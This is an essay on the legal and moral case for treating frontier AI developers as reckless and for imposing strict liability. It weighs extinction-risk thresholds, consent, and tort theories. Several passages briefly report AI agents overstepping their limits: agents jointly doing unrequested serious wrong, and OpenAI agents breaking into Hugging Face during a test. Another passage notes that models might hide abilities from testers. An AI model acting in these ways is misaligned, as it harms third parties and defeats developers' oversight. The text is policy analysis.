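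Every frontier developer now knows that agents pursuing an assigned goal can act together to do serious wrong that nobody asked for, and that the company running them may find out after the victim does. Before July, a developer could treat that combination as hypothetical. The incident makes it harder for a developer to say that it expects its containment to work, though it does not show that present systems could kill everybody. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published earlier in the year, concluded that present systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control.

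Whether developers *disregard* the risk depends on how much risk they believe is left after their precautions. They may object that they don't disregard it, because they spend a great deal on safety. But suppose the man burning brush in Douglas's example keeps a bucket of water beside him. He has thought about the fire, but if he knows that one bucket would probably not stop it, he is still disregarding the risk that remains.

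### How large a risk is too large?

The Model Penal Code gives no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the definition, says that the risks a person may not legally ignore cannot be defined precisely. The size of the possible harm must matter as well as its probability, since a 1 per cent risk is trivial when the harm is a scratched car but not when it is the death of the passengers.

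In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who comes to a rising drawbridge and offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody in the car, including two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. But Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 10<sup>-30</sup>, which is far less than the risk of crossing a street.

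The acceptable risk of human extinction lies somewhere between these two levels. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average, which Häggström considers a great many deaths for one product. He doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2 per cent.

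Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, and the industry produces that many in a fairly short time. Anyone who accepts a 2 per cent risk must therefore mean 2 per cent for the whole enterprise, shared among all the companies in it.

A risk of 10 per cent is substantial by any of these standards, since it is not much below the one in six of Russian roulette. A developer can answer that its current model carries hardly any of this risk, which comes from systems that nobody has built yet. Releasing the current model may well not be reckless, then. But the developer is working towards those later systems, and Hubinger says that researchers have no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A driver who has heard that a bridge ahead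 may be down is not endangering his passengers while he is still ten miles away, but he has to know where he will brake and that his brakes work.

### Could the benefits justify it?

The Model Penal Code's reporter, whom the Hawaii State Legislature quotes, observed that a person with a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, can create even a substantial risk without being reckless. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) similarly argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence that shared our aims might cure both.

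A simple calculation shows how much risk this could justify. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose that succeeding one year sooner would prevent all of those deaths, but that the hurry adds a one-off risk of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected gains and losses are equal when the added risk is

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 per cent.

Above that level, hurrying loses more lives than it saves. Only the risk that a year's delay would remove counts here. If a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, waiting would save 80 million lives in expectation and lose 60 million. If the work would not reduce the risk at all, waiting would lose those 60 million lives and save none.

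Bostrom reaches a much higher figure by comparing building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with rejuvenation medicine they would have 1,400. If *x* is the chance that everybody dies at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised this argument for the readers of his newsletter. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, so at least one frontier developer knows it well.

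Developers can also delay a launch, and Bostrom works out how long it would be worth waiting. By his basic formula, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait about nine years when the risk starts at 50 per cent, but to launch at once when it starts at 10 per cent. The second result depends on a questionable simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that one in forty dies each year, which would be 200 million deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. With that lower number, waiting a year is worthwhile at 10 per cent risk, even when we count years of life as he does. The simplification hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, but it makes the loss from a short delay look about three times as large as it is.

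Bostrom does not recommend a policy, but if pressed for a practical lesson, he would have developers move quickly until they can build superintelligence and then be ready to pause before fully deploying it, because he expects safety work to achieve the most at that stage.

Both calculations leave out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says anyone looking for the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors. In earlier work he estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. If each of them counted as much as a living person, the break-even risk for building superintelligence a year sooner would fall from 0.75 per cent to about six in a billion. Some philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything, so this figure is much more contentious than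 the first. But few people think the end of humanity would be only as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

The calculations also assume that success would stop people dying almost at once, although new treatments usually need years of trials. But they omit a possible benefit of superintelligence, which is protecting humanity from other catastrophes, such as engineered plagues.

A developer also has to show that it is taking the risk for the sake of these benefits, because the Code's definition takes account of the purpose of the conduct. Bostrom's comparison to an operation doesn't apply to a company that releases a somewhat better chatbot to keep its customers. A company that builds AI to displace a more dangerous rival has a better justification, if it has honestly estimated both its own risk and the rival's.

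### Consent to the risk

Bostrom's heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. Bostrom recognises that the old, the ill and the miserable have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, but a developer cannot impose the risk only on people who accept it. His formula also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97 per cent of people, with very long lives for the rest. Hardly anyone would think a company should be allowed to bring about the second outcome, however many years of life it gained in total, because the people who died would get nothing from the years that others enjoyed.

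Several philosophers have concluded that adding up benefits cannot settle whether someone may impose a risk. David McCarthy argued in "Rights, Explanation, and Risks" (1997) that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, so imposing a risk can wrong them even if no harm results. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk on a person narrows her freedom to shape her own life, and that we must be able to justify it to her individually. If somebody lays a trap on one of the paths I could take home, for example, I have lost a safe option even if I go another way.

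The obvious reply is that requiring everyone's consent would forbid nearly all activity. Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and airlines do the same to people in the cities they fly over. As Häggström reports, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it inappropriate to speak of informed consent unless each person can opt out, and giving each person a veto over a large engineering project would in effect prohibit the project.

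None of these philosophers requires a veto. McCarthy allows that infringing a right against risk can be permissible, though compensation may then be due. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Driving passes this test fairly well, because drivers endanger one another and nearly all of us gain from having roads.

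Frontier AI is harder to defend in this way. A few companies impose the risk on everyone, and nobody imposes a comparable risk on them. Compensation is impossible after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A developer could argue that the risk works to each person's advantage because everyone would share in the cures. That argument would have some force if an arrangement guaranteed people a share, but a hope that prices will fall does not guarantee it.

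In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström accepts that unanimity is too much to ask. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence, and he objects that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. He also doubts that ordinary people would risk dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand. If they were asked how much risk they would take, he thinks most would find the question absurd rather than answer 20 per cent or even 1 per cent.

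Strictly speaking, a majority cannot consent on behalf of a minority that refuses. But people commonly accept that a fair political decision can authorise risks to those who voted against it, such as building a motorway on which someone will eventually die. The requirement is therefore demanding but not absurd. Häggström thinks meeting it would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he found in 2025 that there had been none. Until something like this happens, developers can rely only on their own judgement that the rest of us should be glad they took the risk.

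### The comparison with Trinity

Frontier developers are not the first to face such a decision. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this possibility and found it very unlikely. They nevertheless closed their report by saying that the complexity of the argument made further work "highly desirable".

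Häggström compares this with the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. The report found that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The people in charge went ahead in both cases.

The physicists' report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so the project could not have ignored its last sentence, though that sentence does suggest that some doubt remained. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton had told her he would have stopped if the odds of disaster had been worse than about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe disputed that anyone had calculated such odds. If Compton did hold himself to that limit, the most risk he would accept was thousands of times smaller than the risk several AI leaders say they are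 running.

The physicists also had established theory to work from. They could compare the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose as radiation, and they found a wide margin of safety. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a more capable system will have or what it will do. Häggström argues that testing cannot make up for this lack, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a sufficiently clever model might hide its abilities from the testers. A company also has to run a model internally to test it, which is itself dangerous if the model is dangerous.

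Häggström concludes that this uncertainty heightens a developer's responsibility. The taxi driver knew his odds, risked only four lives and asked his passengers, whereas Altman, deciding whether to release GPT-5, had no reliable odds, risked far more lives and asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks each difference strengthens the case for restraint, and that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a related argument about governments in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They say that under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a state for failing to act against a possibly irreversible harm.

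Bostrom could reply that 170,000 deaths a day are irreversible too. But people can end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, while nobody can reverse an extinction. This asymmetry favours waiting as long as waiting is likely to teach us something, though less strongly if, as Bostrom fears, a pause might become a permanent ban. Uncertainty doesn't by itself make a risk larger, since the true figure could as easily be lower than the estimate as higher. It increases responsibility mainly because the developer then has to investigate the risk before going on.

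### The sincere optimist

Some developers think the risk is tiny. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says any figure is a wild guess but that AI doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison still leaves room for a fair amount of risk. Other experts complain that the predictions lack detail. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. In the same article, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily make a working pathogen, because many steps have to go right in the right order.

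A developer who honestly believes there is no substantial risk is not reckless under the Code, but he may be negligent if he should have been aware of one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give one reason to think he should have been. They describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientists may fail to make AI extremely powerful, or governments may ban it. If AI does become extremely powerful, it may have goals that leave us alone, or people may reliably detect and disable any system that does not. Humanity needs only one of these to work, but they argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in these stories.

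How much confidence is that? If each of the four had an even chance of working when the others had failed, the risk would be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. To bring it below 0.75 per cent, an optimist would need to be about 71 per cent sure of each. That is optimistic but hardly foolish. To bring it down to one in a million he would need to be about 97 per cent sure of each, or almost certain of one, and it is difficult to see what evidence could support that. (Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years, so their risk is broader than Hubinger's.)

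The optimist also has to consider that the experts who disagree with him might be right. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that the risk is zero, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that those who put it at 10 per cent are right. His own estimate should then be 1 per cent, which is above the break-even figure for hurrying by a year. If he understands that and goes ahead, he does so aware of a substantial risk. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to be almost certain that Hinton and Amodei are mistaken.

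A developer who sincerely believes the danger is remote may therefore be reckless, negligent or neither, depending on how he reached that belief. If he has studied the opposing arguments, commissioned tests that could prove him wrong and still finds the danger remote, he has not been careless, even if he turns out to be mistaken. If he never looked into the question, or believes what his investors would like him to believe, he is negligent in Feinberg's sense. Developers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more cannot defend themselves by saying they thought it remote.

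### If nothing goes wrong

Two people drive home equally drunk. One meets nobody, and the other kills a child who runs into the road. Most people blame the second driver much more, although only luck separates them. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this puzzle *moral luck* in 1976. The law generally matches this reaction. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly killing someone is a felony, while recklessly endangering someone who escapes unhurt is a misdemeanour.

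The definition of recklessness allows people to blame a developer for risking human extinction even if it never happens, because whether a risk was justified depends on what the person knew when he took it. People who want to hold developers to account for this risk must blame them for taking it, while everyone is still alive. If blame depended on extinction happening, nobody would be left to assign it.

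Luck can still affect what a developer owes afterwards, because a company has to help and compensate people only if its gamble injures them. Success may also bring it gratitude. Williams thought that some choices could be justified only by how they turned out. His example was a painter called Gauguin, who deserts his family for his art and could be vindicated only by painting well. If an AI company cured cancer, many people would likewise feel that the result justified the risks it had taken. But Gauguin's family could still complain, and so could anyone whose life the company had risked without their consent.

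A safe outcome is also poor evidence that a developer was careful, because a model with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe will cause none nine times out of ten. Ten safe releases in a row would be some evidence that the risk of each was below 10 per cent, since at that level the chance of all ten being safe would be only 35 per cent. They would be much weaker evidence about an eleventh model that was far more capable than the rest.

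## Why should anyone pay for harm that reasonable care did not prevent?

Under ordinary accident law, people hurt by a properly tested model bear their own losses. For a few activities, though, English and American courts impose strict liability, which makes even a careful person pay. The best-known case involved a reservoir.

### The flooded mine

In 1860 the owners of a Lancashire mill hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir on their land. The water broke through into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded the coal mine next door. The mill owners had done nothing wrong themselves, and they were not legally responsible for the carelessness of the contractors, who were independent. The House of Lords still ruled for the mine's operator in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868).

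The judges gave different reasons. In the lower court, Mr Justice Blackburn stressed that the mill owners had, for their own purposes, brought onto their land something that "will naturally do mischief if it escape". In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land and held that the owners had therefore acted "at their own peril".

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) finds neither reason adequate. Water in a pipe and fire in a fireplace will also do mischief if they escape, and he doubts Blackburn would have wanted strict liability for those. He thinks Cairns came closer, because the reservoir exposed the local miners to a danger that was not part of their way of life.

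American lawyers have tried to turn this idea into a test. Under the second Restatement of Torts (1977), someone who carries out an "abnormally dangerous" activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they took "the utmost care". A court weighs six factors to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: how likely harm is, how bad it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

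The third Restatement has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be common. Blasting with explosives meets both. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but most adults drive, so ordinary negligence rules apply.

Simons calls the older test "spongy and indeterminate" in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*. The newer test also leaves out the activity's value to the community. That value can help show that it was not careless to engage in the activity in the first place, but it has little to do with who should pay when the activity hurts somebody.

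Neither test explains why a careful person should have to pay when the danger is uncommon. As Simons complains, the second Restatement mostly repeated its rules as if they were reasons. It explained, for example, that the keeper of a wild animal must pay because he has created a danger "not normal to the locality". Legal theorists have offered better reasons, but they disagree about whether the person who pays has done anything wrong.

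### Risks that run one way

Fletcher argues that people may recover for harm from *nonreciprocal risks*, which are greater than the risks they impose in return and different in kind. An airliner endangers the people in the houses beneath it, who do not endanger it. If it crashes on them, its owner should pay even if nobody proves fault. Two aircraft flying near each other pose roughly equal risks to each other, so after a mid-air collision neither side should recover without proving that the other was negligent.

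The same reasoning fits *Rylands*. Fletcher thinks the mill owners should have won if their mill had stood in textile country, among other mills with reservoirs. The reasoning also fits *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), in which a crew kept their ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock, and Minnesota's Supreme Court made the ship's owners pay $500 while accepting that the crew had acted reasonably. If two ships had shared a single buoy and scraped each other, neither owner would have owed anything.

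Flying, Fletcher's best example, fails both conditions of the third Restatement's test because it is now common and very safe. According to Simons, the drafters left open whether airlines should be strictly liable for damage on the ground. But a common activity can still impose risks that are not reciprocal. Millions of people fly, yet a farmer who never does still bears the risk from aircraft passing over his roof.

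Reciprocity also does not settle how to treat a one-sided risk. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, the legal philosopher Gregory Keating (2025) contrasts *Rylands* with *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), in which a steam boiler exploded and damaged a neighbour's property. New York's highest court refused to impose strict liability, partly because the neighbour was free to impose similar risks himself. Both courts tried to put the parties on an equal footing, but the New York rule encourages everyone to impose more risk, and the freedom to do so is of little use to a neighbour who doesn't need a boiler.

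Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's theory doesn't work. An airline gains nothing from a crash. Any unfair gain comes from flying over people on the days when it doesn't crash. On Fletcher's reasoning, then, it should pay everyone under its routes, whether or not it ever hits them. Hurd concludes that the theory implies we should tax people for the risks they create instead of letting victims sue for harm.

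She also doubts that anyone can sort risks into kinds. If one man keeps an ocelot, which pounces from above, and his neighbour hangs heavy safes over the pavement, it is unclear whether they impose the same kind of risk on each other. Comparing a pit bull's owner fairly with the people next door would also mean counting the risks from their pond, tractor and rat poison. Finally, she denies that a risk wrongs anyone if it never leads to harm, because someone who unknowingly walks under a safe and is not hit is no worse off.

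Risks are hard to sort in close cases, but we don't need a complete list to see that a family asleep under a flight path is not endangering the plane. Her last objection assumes that a risk alone cannot wrong anyone, which McCarthy and Oberdiek deny. Her first objection is the most damaging. A defender of Fletcher might answer that a reliable promise to compensate takes much of the risk off the people below, so an airline that always pays after a crash has treated everyone fairly, including the people its planes never hit. This answer is convincing when a crash damages roofs, but much less so when it kills people.

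### Harming without repairing

Keating (2014), in *Strict Liability Wrongs*, thinks the wrong lies in failing to repair the harm afterwards, which he calls "harming-without-repairing". The crew in *Vincent* were right to stay at the dock, but the shipowners would have wronged the dock's owner if they had saved their ship by damaging his dock and then not paid for the damage. Keating calls harming him a *conditional wrong*, permissible only if they repaired the harm.

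Keating's other main example is a New York cement plant that covered its neighbours' land with dust even though it had installed the best available equipment. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), the state's highest court let the plant keep operating on condition that it paid for the damage, rather than following the court's own precedents and ordering the plant to stop.

For businesses, Keating adds an argument from fairness. A company takes risks for its own advantage and keeps the profit when things go well, so it is fair for it to bear the losses when things go badly. Strangers it injures gained nothing from the business. Customers gained something, but usually far less than they lose from a serious injury. If the company pays, it can use its prices and insurance to spread the loss among everyone who benefits, instead of leaving it with whoever was hurt.

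However, it is hard to say who benefits from an activity. Simons points out that blasting may benefit all of us by making buildings cheaper, while a neighbour gets nothing from a family's dog. Yet blasters are strictly liable everywhere, and about half of American states do not hold a dog's owner strictly liable if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

Cappelletti (2024), in *Justifying Harm-Based Strict Liability*, argues that harming without repairing is better seen as a moral wrong than a legal one, and that harm-based strict liability does not depend on wrongdoing. Court practice seems to support him, since the owner of a damaged dock can generally sue as soon as the damage happens, without first asking for repairs and being refused.

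Cappelletti also finds two ideas in Keating's principle that burdens should be proportional to benefits, and says they can conflict. One is that those who benefit from a risk should bear its costs, and the other is that nobody should bear a loss out of all proportion to their benefit. They might conflict over injuries at a zoo, for example. Under the third Restatement, a neighbour mauled by an escaped tiger need not prove negligence, but a visitor must, because she came to the zoo for her own benefit. The first idea seems to support this rule, but the second implies that the zoo should pay the visitor too, even if it was not negligent.

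Keating's 2025 replies address four other critics. One of them, Papayannis (2025), argues in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice* that Keating turns strict liability into a price for harming people, like a restaurant bill. Papayannis thinks the injurer has broken a duty not to harm, even if he could not have kept it. His example is a prisoner in the film *The Deer Hunter* who plays Russian roulette because it is his only chance of escape. The prisoner has a good reason to risk killing himself but no good reason to kill himself. Likewise, a society may have good reasons to allow a dangerous activity without having any reason to allow the injuries it causes.

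Keating answers that a price lets people do as much harm as they can pay for. Strict liability, he argues, is a stricter form of responsibility than negligence and covers harm that care could not prevent as well as harm that it could. He also thinks it is misleading to tell people who were justified in causing harm that they should have caused none. The court in *Boomer* knew how to stop the dust and chose not to. A company that pays for a death also hasn't kept a duty to do no harm by paying, because money cannot undo the death.

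Keating is more convincing about *Boomer* and *Vincent*, where harm was certain or very likely and the court accepted it, but Papayannis is more convincing about accidents, where people accepted only a risk. A catastrophe from a carefully tested technology would be an accident. Keating has since returned to the question of conditional wrongs, and in *Seven Critics* (2026) he maintains that he can, for the most part, meet the objections.

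### Answering for outcomes

*Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) recounts Thomas Nagel's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nagel thought the driver would feel terrible about his part in the death but would have no reason to reproach himself. Most of us would think it strange if he felt no worse than a passer-by who saw it happen.

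Tony Honoré, Hart's co-author on causation, used the term *outcome responsibility* for this tie between people and the results of their acts. In "Responsibility and Luck" (1988), he argued that we could not think of ourselves as people with a character and a history if we disowned those results. We take credit for successes that owe something to luck, so we should accept responsibility for the failures too. He compared acting to placing a bet, and thought it fair to hold people responsible for how their bets turn out because a person of normal abilities wins more often than he loses.

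Honoré thought that being responsible for an outcome was not enough to make someone liable to pay for it. The law needed a further reason, such as fault or an activity that carried a special risk. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, had a stricter test for outcome responsibility itself. He held that people are responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen and avoided it. He did not think outcome responsibility alone could support a general rule of strict liability, because when two people collide, both may be responsible for the outcome. Their relative fault can then decide which of them should pay.

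Outcome responsibility therefore explains why an injurer is a better candidate to pay than a random stranger, but not why he should pay when he was careful. It also requires an action. A man who has a heart attack and falls on somebody has not acted, so he is not responsible for the injury on either account.

### How much to do

Economists focus more on how liability rules affect behavior than on what the injurer owes the victim. In "Strict Liability Versus Negligence" (1980), Steven Shavell pointed out that the harm an activity causes depends on how much people do it as well as how carefully. Negligence rules mainly affect how carefully they do it.

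Suppose a quarry owner earns $5,000 from his first blast of the month, $3,000 from the second and $1,000 from the third. However carefully he sets them, each does $2,000 of damage to his neighbours on average. If he pays only for negligence, he will set off all three, although the third costs his neighbours twice what it earns him. Under strict liability, he will stop after two. A court could in theory find the third blast negligent, but judges can tell much more easily whether he used too large a charge than whether he blasted too often.

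The rule also has a drawback, because neighbours who expect full compensation have less reason to build further from the quarry. It works best when victims can do little to protect themselves, as with people under a flight path.

This argument gives the neighbours no claim of their own. A tax of $2,000 a blast, paid to the government, would equally limit the owner to two blasts. A fair-minded owner would still think he owed something to the family whose windows he had broken.

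### Handing the task to a machine

According to a more recent argument, the wrong lies in the choice of instrument. People can usually live close together because they notice one another, guess what others are about to do and adjust in time. Someone who gives a task to a thing that can do none of this withdraws the care that other people expect from him, even if his choice is sensible and the risk is low. Once a blaster lights a fuse, for example, the charge will explode even if a child wanders past.

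On this view, a driver who uses a system that helps her steer still exercises her own care, so she should be liable only if she was negligent. A company that deploys a driverless car has given up the ability to exercise such care while the car drives, so it should pay for whatever harm the car does.

The argument is attractive for explosives but weaker for machines that perform well. If a driverless car detects pedestrians sooner than human drivers do and hits fewer of them, a pedestrian may reasonably feel that its owner has shown her more consideration than a human driver would have. Defenders of the argument must then hold that human attention matters in itself, however poor it is, which few pedestrians would believe.

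### The objection from agency

Many legal philosophers think strict liability ignores agency, a person's control over their actions. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, approvingly quoted an earlier judge's view that an injury ordinary care could not prevent is "but the misfortune of the sufferer". Abbas, in *Corporations Choose Differently*, divides the objection into two premises: that responsibility for a harm requires a choice about it, and that someone who takes precautions has chosen not to cause it.

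Abbas accepts the first premise but denies that the second applies to businesses. He imagines a company deciding whether to drill for gas at a site where its engineers expect small earthquakes that no precaution can rule out. Its investors judge projects by the Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above that of a safe government bond, divided by how much the return is likely to vary. Bonds pay 2 per cent. If the company owns the buildings nearby, it expects a return of 8 per cent with a variability of 6, which gives

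(8 − 2) ÷ 6 = 1,

and it decides not to drill. If other people own the buildings and can recover only for negligence, they will bear some of the losses. The company now expects 10 per cent with a variability of 4, which gives

(10 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2,

and it drills. The figures are invented, but they show that the company could avoid this "unavoidable" damage when the cost would have been its own.

As Abbas says, this reply covers only harm that the company could foresee. Fletcher would also excuse people who could not have known of a danger, so neither would make a developer pay for a danger that nobody could have anticipated.

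The reply may also apply to more people than Abbas intends, because motorists know that careful driving sometimes kills. Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, suggests that if extremely safe self-driving cars became cheap, strict liability might be fair for people who still chose to drive themselves. That consequence seems reasonable, because the freer someone was to avoid an activity, the less he can complain about paying for its accidents.

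Steel says that a duty to compensate somebody doesn't involve anyone's disapproval, though critics often assume that making a careful person pay amounts to blaming him. Nagel called strict liability "irrational" as a moral position. Keating replies that it holds people to account for what their agency brought about, whereas negligence law requires that their agency was *faulty*, and he sees nothing irrational in holding people to account without fault.

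Steel also argues that innocence does not always protect a person's money. Suppose a man reasonably but mistakenly believes that a stranger is attacking him, and moves to strike her. She may defend herself, even if the only way is to throw a box of his at him, losing him the £10,000 inside. Steel asks why, if she may make him lose £10,000 to prevent the injury, she may not take £10,000 from him afterwards to repair it.

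A large bill can still ruin someone who did nothing wrong. This is a serious objection to holding uninsured individuals strictly liable, but a weaker one when the defendant is a company that can insure against the loss or raise its prices.

### Who deserves blame?

The theories disagree most about when, if ever, a careful injurer has done wrong.

| Ground for payment | What is wrong, if anything | Is a careful injurer to blame? |
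|---|---|---|
| One-sided risk (Fletcher) | Nothing, if the risk was reasonable | No |
| Fairness (Keating) | Harming without repairing | Only if he fails to repair |
| Duty not to harm (Papayannis) | The harm itself | No, if he could not have prevented it |
| Outcome responsibility (Honoré, Perry) | Nothing, without fault | No |
| Level of activity (Shavell) | Nothing | No |
| Handing care to a machine | Giving up the ability to care | Possibly, since he chose to |

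On Papayannis's view, a wrong need not involve blame. If a careful company breaks a duty it could not have met, its victims can truthfully say that it wronged them, but they should not call it careless. The machine argument comes closest to implying blame, because the company deliberately gave up the ability to take care. If giving up that ability is wrong, it is wrong before anyone gets hurt, and paying the victims afterwards would not fully answer the criticism.

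Keating holds that a careful injurer becomes blameworthy by refusing to pay for the harm or by spending years avoiding payment. It would also be hard to defend a company that knew from the start it could never pay for the harm it might cause. Keating accepts that money only partly repairs a death, and he does not conclude that all blasting is wrong. But if permission to endanger people depends on repairing the harm, a company that cannot expect to provide even the repair that money allows has no claim to that permission.

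## Should frontier AI development carry strict liability?

Strict liability would make it much easier for people injured by a frontier model to bring a claim, because they would not have to show that its developer was careless. They normally have to show this now in the United States, where Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Courts could impose strict liability by deciding that developing frontier AI, like blasting with explosives, is abnormally dangerous, and legislatures could impose it by statute.

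### Applying the test for abnormal danger

Under the third Restatement's test, an activity carries strict liability only if it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. Courts have usually also required that the danger come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of it. The test gives different results for training a model, using it inside the developer's company and releasing it.

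| Condition | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable, highly significant risk of physical harm | Only if the model can affect the outside world | Plausible for the most capable agents | Plausible for models that could help make a weapon |
| Risk remains despite reasonable care | Probably | Probably | Probably, since users find ways past filters |
| Uncommon | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | Doubtful |
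| Danger lies in the activity itself | Yes | Yes | Yes for a malfunction, no for misuse |

A model cannot hurt anyone while it is only learning to predict text. But developers also train and test agents by letting them carry out tasks on computers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. That attack injured no one, so it is weak evidence of a risk of physical harm, though the same skills could kill people if used against a power grid. The best evidence of a risk of physical harm from releasing a model concerns biology. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

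In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) bases her case for strict liability on an admission by AI's creators that they do not know what the technology can do. This helps to meet the condition about care, because nobody can take precautions against an ability they don't know about. It helps less with foreseeability, because a danger that nobody can describe is hard to call foreseeable. Her argument therefore works only if developers need to foresee just the general kind of harm. That seems enough, since a tiger's owner is strictly liable for a bite even without knowing in advance whom the tiger would bite.

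Few companies can train a frontier model, but that may not make releasing one uncommon. The third Restatement treats supplying electricity as a common activity, although few companies do it, because the wires run everywhere. Chatbots are now nearly as widespread. Dangerous abilities are spreading too. In April 2026 Jack Clark predicted that open Chinese models would match the hacking skills of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If strict liability requires an activity to be uncommon, the case for it oddly weakens as more companies release dangerous models. The second Restatement avoids this by treating commonness as one of six factors, but it also lets a court count AI's value to the community in the developer's favour.

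Misuse is the largest obstacle to strict liability. In a 1985 case about a gun maker, Oregon's highest court held that the danger must be "inherent in the activity itself", and courts elsewhere have generally refused to make sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The doctrine therefore fits best when developers use highly capable agents internally, and worst when a criminal uses a released model to do harm.

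### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, has made the fullest case for strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that courts applying negligence law seldom examine the decision to do something dangerous in the first place. If a driver runs someone over in an SUV, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Shavell made a similar point about the quarry owner.

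He thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would likewise probably escape liability if a criminal got past its safeguards and used the model for a massive scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. That goes too far, because knowingly relying on weak safeguards is good evidence of negligence. His point is stronger for a developer that took every known precaution. Safety research is so immature that best practice may not be good enough, and he wants developers to treat the remaining risk as a threat to their profits.

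Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that the core problem is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them, and that the key advantage of liability is that it addresses this directly. Liability also draws on what developers know, because a developer that expects to pay for any harm can choose its own precautions, whereas a regulator has to write rules in advance.

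Weil would add compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes an insurance requirement that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could train or deploy a powerful model only if an insurer agreed to cover it, which would restrain executives who think the danger is remote. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that legislators announce the rules before the first case arises and put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

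### Nobody can sue over extinction

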